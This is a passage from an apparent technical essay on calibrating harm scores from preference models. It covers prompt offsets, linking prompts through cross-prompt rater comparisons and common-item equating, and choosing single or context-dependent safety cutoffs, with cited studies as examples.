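A preference model computes every score with the same network, so what it learns from one prompt affects its scores on others. If raters prefer answers without an exact dose on a thousand medical prompts, the network may learn to score exact doses as more harmful. If every answer to a new prompt states an exact dose, it may then give them all high harm scores. Training also starts from a language model that was trained on a lot of text about poisons and laundry, and similar texts tend to get similar scores.

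Refusals are another possible source, because chatbots refuse in much the same words whatever the request. If the network gives all refusals similar scores, and raters compare a refusal with a compliant answer on many prompts, the refusals serve as unintended anchor items.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the useful information in the models' scores depends on the models receiving the actual prompt. Across HelpSteer prompts, the six models' mean scores correlated with mean human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. But some of the variation in scores between prompts is spurious. On HelpSteer2, mean human ratings hardly differed between prompts, yet 34 to 64 percent of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts. The models also tended to give lower scores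 to answers to longer prompts, although people rated those answers about the same as answers to shorter ones.

None of this guarantees good offsets for harm. When raters compare two answers about sedatives, anything the network adds to both scores because of the topic cancels. If raters only see a named drug with a dose compared against the same drug without one, the network can learn that doses matter without learning that drugging someone is worse than spoiling a shirt. Offsets may be more reliable for helpfulness, because many faults, such as ignoring the question, look alike on every prompt. A developer should treat a harm model's offsets as a guess and check them against labels from many topics. The developer should also do this check before subtracting the offsets, since they may be the best information available.

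### Comparing answers to different prompts

Raters could supply the missing information by comparing answers across prompts. In the earlier example, the bleach tip had a fitted score of 2, and the sedative answer that named a drug without a dose had a score of 1. Suppose 95 percent of raters judge that sedative answer to be more harmful than the bleach tip. The log-odds of 95 percent are 2.9, so the sedative answer should score 2.9 above the bleach tip instead of 1 below it. The scores of all the sedative answers must therefore rise by 3.9 relative to those of the stain answers.

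Each such link removes one unknown. With 10,000 prompts, 9,999 links reduce 10,000 offsets to one if they connect every prompt to every other, directly or through a chain. If raters link cooking prompts only to cooking prompts and weapons prompts only to weapons prompts, two offsets remain. More links can't remove the last offset, so somebody has to set it using labels, a reject option or a borderline item.

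How precisely we can compare two prompts depends on how many links separate them. If 100 raters split about evenly on a pair, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2. For two prompts at opposite ends of a chain of 25 such links, the standard error would be 1.0. If raters instead compare every prompt's answers with one central item, any two prompts are two links apart and the standard error is 0.28.

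A comparison links two prompts poorly when one answer is almost certain to win. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken such a comparison to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one answer wins. A pair that splits 99 to 1 therefore provides about a twenty-fifth as much information as an evenly split pair. Linking laundry tips to poisoning instructions requires intermediate prompts, perhaps about cleaning products and then medicines.

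Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that comparisons across prompts also improve the data. Two answers to the same prompt by the same chatbot are often similar, so raters are more likely to misorder them. In one of their examples, with normally distributed scores, an annotator orders 67.5 percent of pairs correctly, and doubling the variance raises this to 72.5 percent. Pairing answers at random across prompts would double the variance if average scores varied as much between prompts as scores vary within a single prompt.

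They then trained preference models on 40,000 pairs from datasets of harmlessness and helpfulness prompts, using answers from six language models. Cross-prompt pairs gave better results than pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Shen and colleagues also found gains when an algorithm chose which pairs to annotate, whichever of eight selection methods they used.

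These experiments do not test whether a cutoff carries over to new prompts. Sun and colleagues judged the models by how well they picked the best of 500 answers to one prompt, and a prompt offset cannot affect that choice because it shifts all 500 scores equally. They also used existing preference models in place of human annotators. Such a model scores every answer, so it can compare any two unrelated answers, but its own offsets may be arbitrary. If they are, a new model trained on its comparisons would learn them too.

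People can make some comparisons of this kind. Thurstone's students compared vagrancy with forgery and seduction, and examiners compare scripts that answer different questions. But the names of offences are short and familiar, while a rater of chatbot responses has to read two requests and two answers, then weigh, say, a crude insult against a risky diet. The nurse and the librarian might each do this consistently and still disagree, in which case there is no common order to recover from the links.

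The question raters answer is also ambiguous. A rater comparing a refusal to explain how to drug someone with bad laundry advice to use bleach may choose the refusal as more harmful, because the request was so alarming. The instructions should ask how much harm the answer adds. A developer could test whether raters understand this by including refusals of dangerous requests among the pairs. If raters often judge these refusals to be worse than bad laundry advice, they are judging the prompts. Developers should run a trial with human raters before any large project.

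### Linking scales through common items

Exam boards have a standard way to compare scores when different groups take different exams. Suppose last year's candidates averaged 65 marks and this year's averaged 60. The new exam may be harder, or the new candidates may be weaker. If the two exams share ten questions and both groups do equally well on those, the groups are equally able and the new exam is 5 marks harder. A pass mark of 50 should then become 45. Testing specialists call this method *equating* and the shared questions *common items*.

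The same arithmetic can carry a cutoff from one preference model to its replacement. Suppose the old model scores four responses −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the new model scores the same responses 1, 3, 5 and 7. Every new score is twice the old one plus 3, so an old cutoff of 0.5 becomes 4. Real scores would not fit a line perfectly, and a developer would need far more than four responses from every topic of interest.

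New prompts are harder to link to old ones because each response answers only one prompt, so the two sets have no responses in common. A developer could link them by showing raters the same few reference answers, each with its own prompt, beside the responses to every other prompt. This is the central-item arrangement with several central items, so that one bad choice matters less. It works only if raters judge a reference answer the same way wherever it appears, and they may not, since a mild insult may look milder beside a poison recipe.

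Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, applied common-item linking to safety, though to chatbots' behaviour instead of raters' judgements. They gave 315 dangerous prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models and modelled the probability of a safe response:

P(model j responds safely to prompt i in language L) = σ( α(i)·[θ(j) + δ(j, L) − β(i) − γ(L) − τ(i, L)] )

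The term θ(j) is model j's general safety, and δ(j, L) is the change in its safety in language L. The term β(i) is prompt i's difficulty in English, γ(L) is the difficulty language L adds overall, and τ(i, L) is any extra difficulty specific to prompt i in language L. The factor α(i) sets how sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones.

Adding 1 to γ(L) and subtracting 1 from every τ(i, L) would leave all the probabilities unchanged, much as a shift between a score and its offset does. Zhang and colleagues resolved this ambiguity by holding τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts. They dropped prompts that nearly every model handled safely or nearly every model failed, then chose those that behaved most similarly in English and the other languages. The fitted model separated safe from unsafe responses well (0.94 on the ranking measure used above) and did fairly well in a language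 left out of the fitting (0.875). Some of the prompts with an unusually large τ were seriously mistranslated, so the method also helps to find faulty items.

If all 40 anchors became harder in Thai for the same reason, the model would attribute the change to Thai itself, because it assumes that the anchors are equally difficult in every language and cannot test this. Harm cutoffs linked in the same way would depend on the same untested assumption. The language effects also differed between chatbots, and 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, contrary to the usual expectation. A cutoff correction that suits one preference model could likewise have the wrong sign for another, so a developer should repeat the linking for each model.

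### One cutoff or many

Even when scores are comparable between prompts, a developer has to decide whether to use the same cutoff for all of them. The case for a single cutoff is strongest when the scores are calibrated probabilities and every unsafe release is equally bad. Suppose a filter blocks cooking answers with a 10 percent chance of being unsafe but releases weapons answers with a 20 percent chance. Releasing a hundred of those cooking answers and blocking a hundred of the weapons answers would prevent ten unsafe releases on average, without blocking any more answers overall. A single cutoff is also easier to explain and audit, and it gives users less reason to lie. A looser cutoff for fiction, for example, would encourage users to claim falsely that they are writing a novel.

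Misses are worse in some settings than in others, though. The same explanation of drug doses may be fine in software for hospital pharmacists and reckless in a homework helper for children. *FlexGuard* (2026) is a moderation model that can serve several standards without retraining. It gives each text a risk score from 0 to 100, and developers block texts scoring 20 or more for strict moderation, 40 or more for moderate and 60 or more for loose. Developers with a small labelled set can instead try every cutoff and keep the one that works best on that set.

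A cutoff that varies with context is mathematically equivalent to a single cutoff on a score that takes context into account, because "score s is above cutoff t" is the same condition as "s − t is above 0". Safe RLHF and the reject option use the second form, which hides each prompt's standard inside the score. It seems better to keep one harm score and put the context into an explicit cutoff, because people can then see which contexts get a looser standard and argue about it. The looser standards should depend more on facts the developer knows, such as who can use the product, than on what a user claims in the prompt.

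Dividing the labels among too many contexts would leave too few for each. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same true error rate of 10 percent. The best and worst languages appeared to differ by an average of 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language, and by 4.6 points with 400. A developer who gave each language its own cutoff based on differences like these would mostly be fitting noise.

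A compromise is to set each topic's cutoff between the overall cutoff and the one estimated from that topic's labels. Suppose the overall cutoff is 0 and the cutoff estimated from a few medical labels is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.5. If true cutoffs also typically vary between topics by about 0.5, the two sources of variation are equally large, and the best estimate is halfway, at 0.5. As more medical labels come in, the standard error shrinks and the best estimate moves closer to the cutoff estimated from those labels alone.
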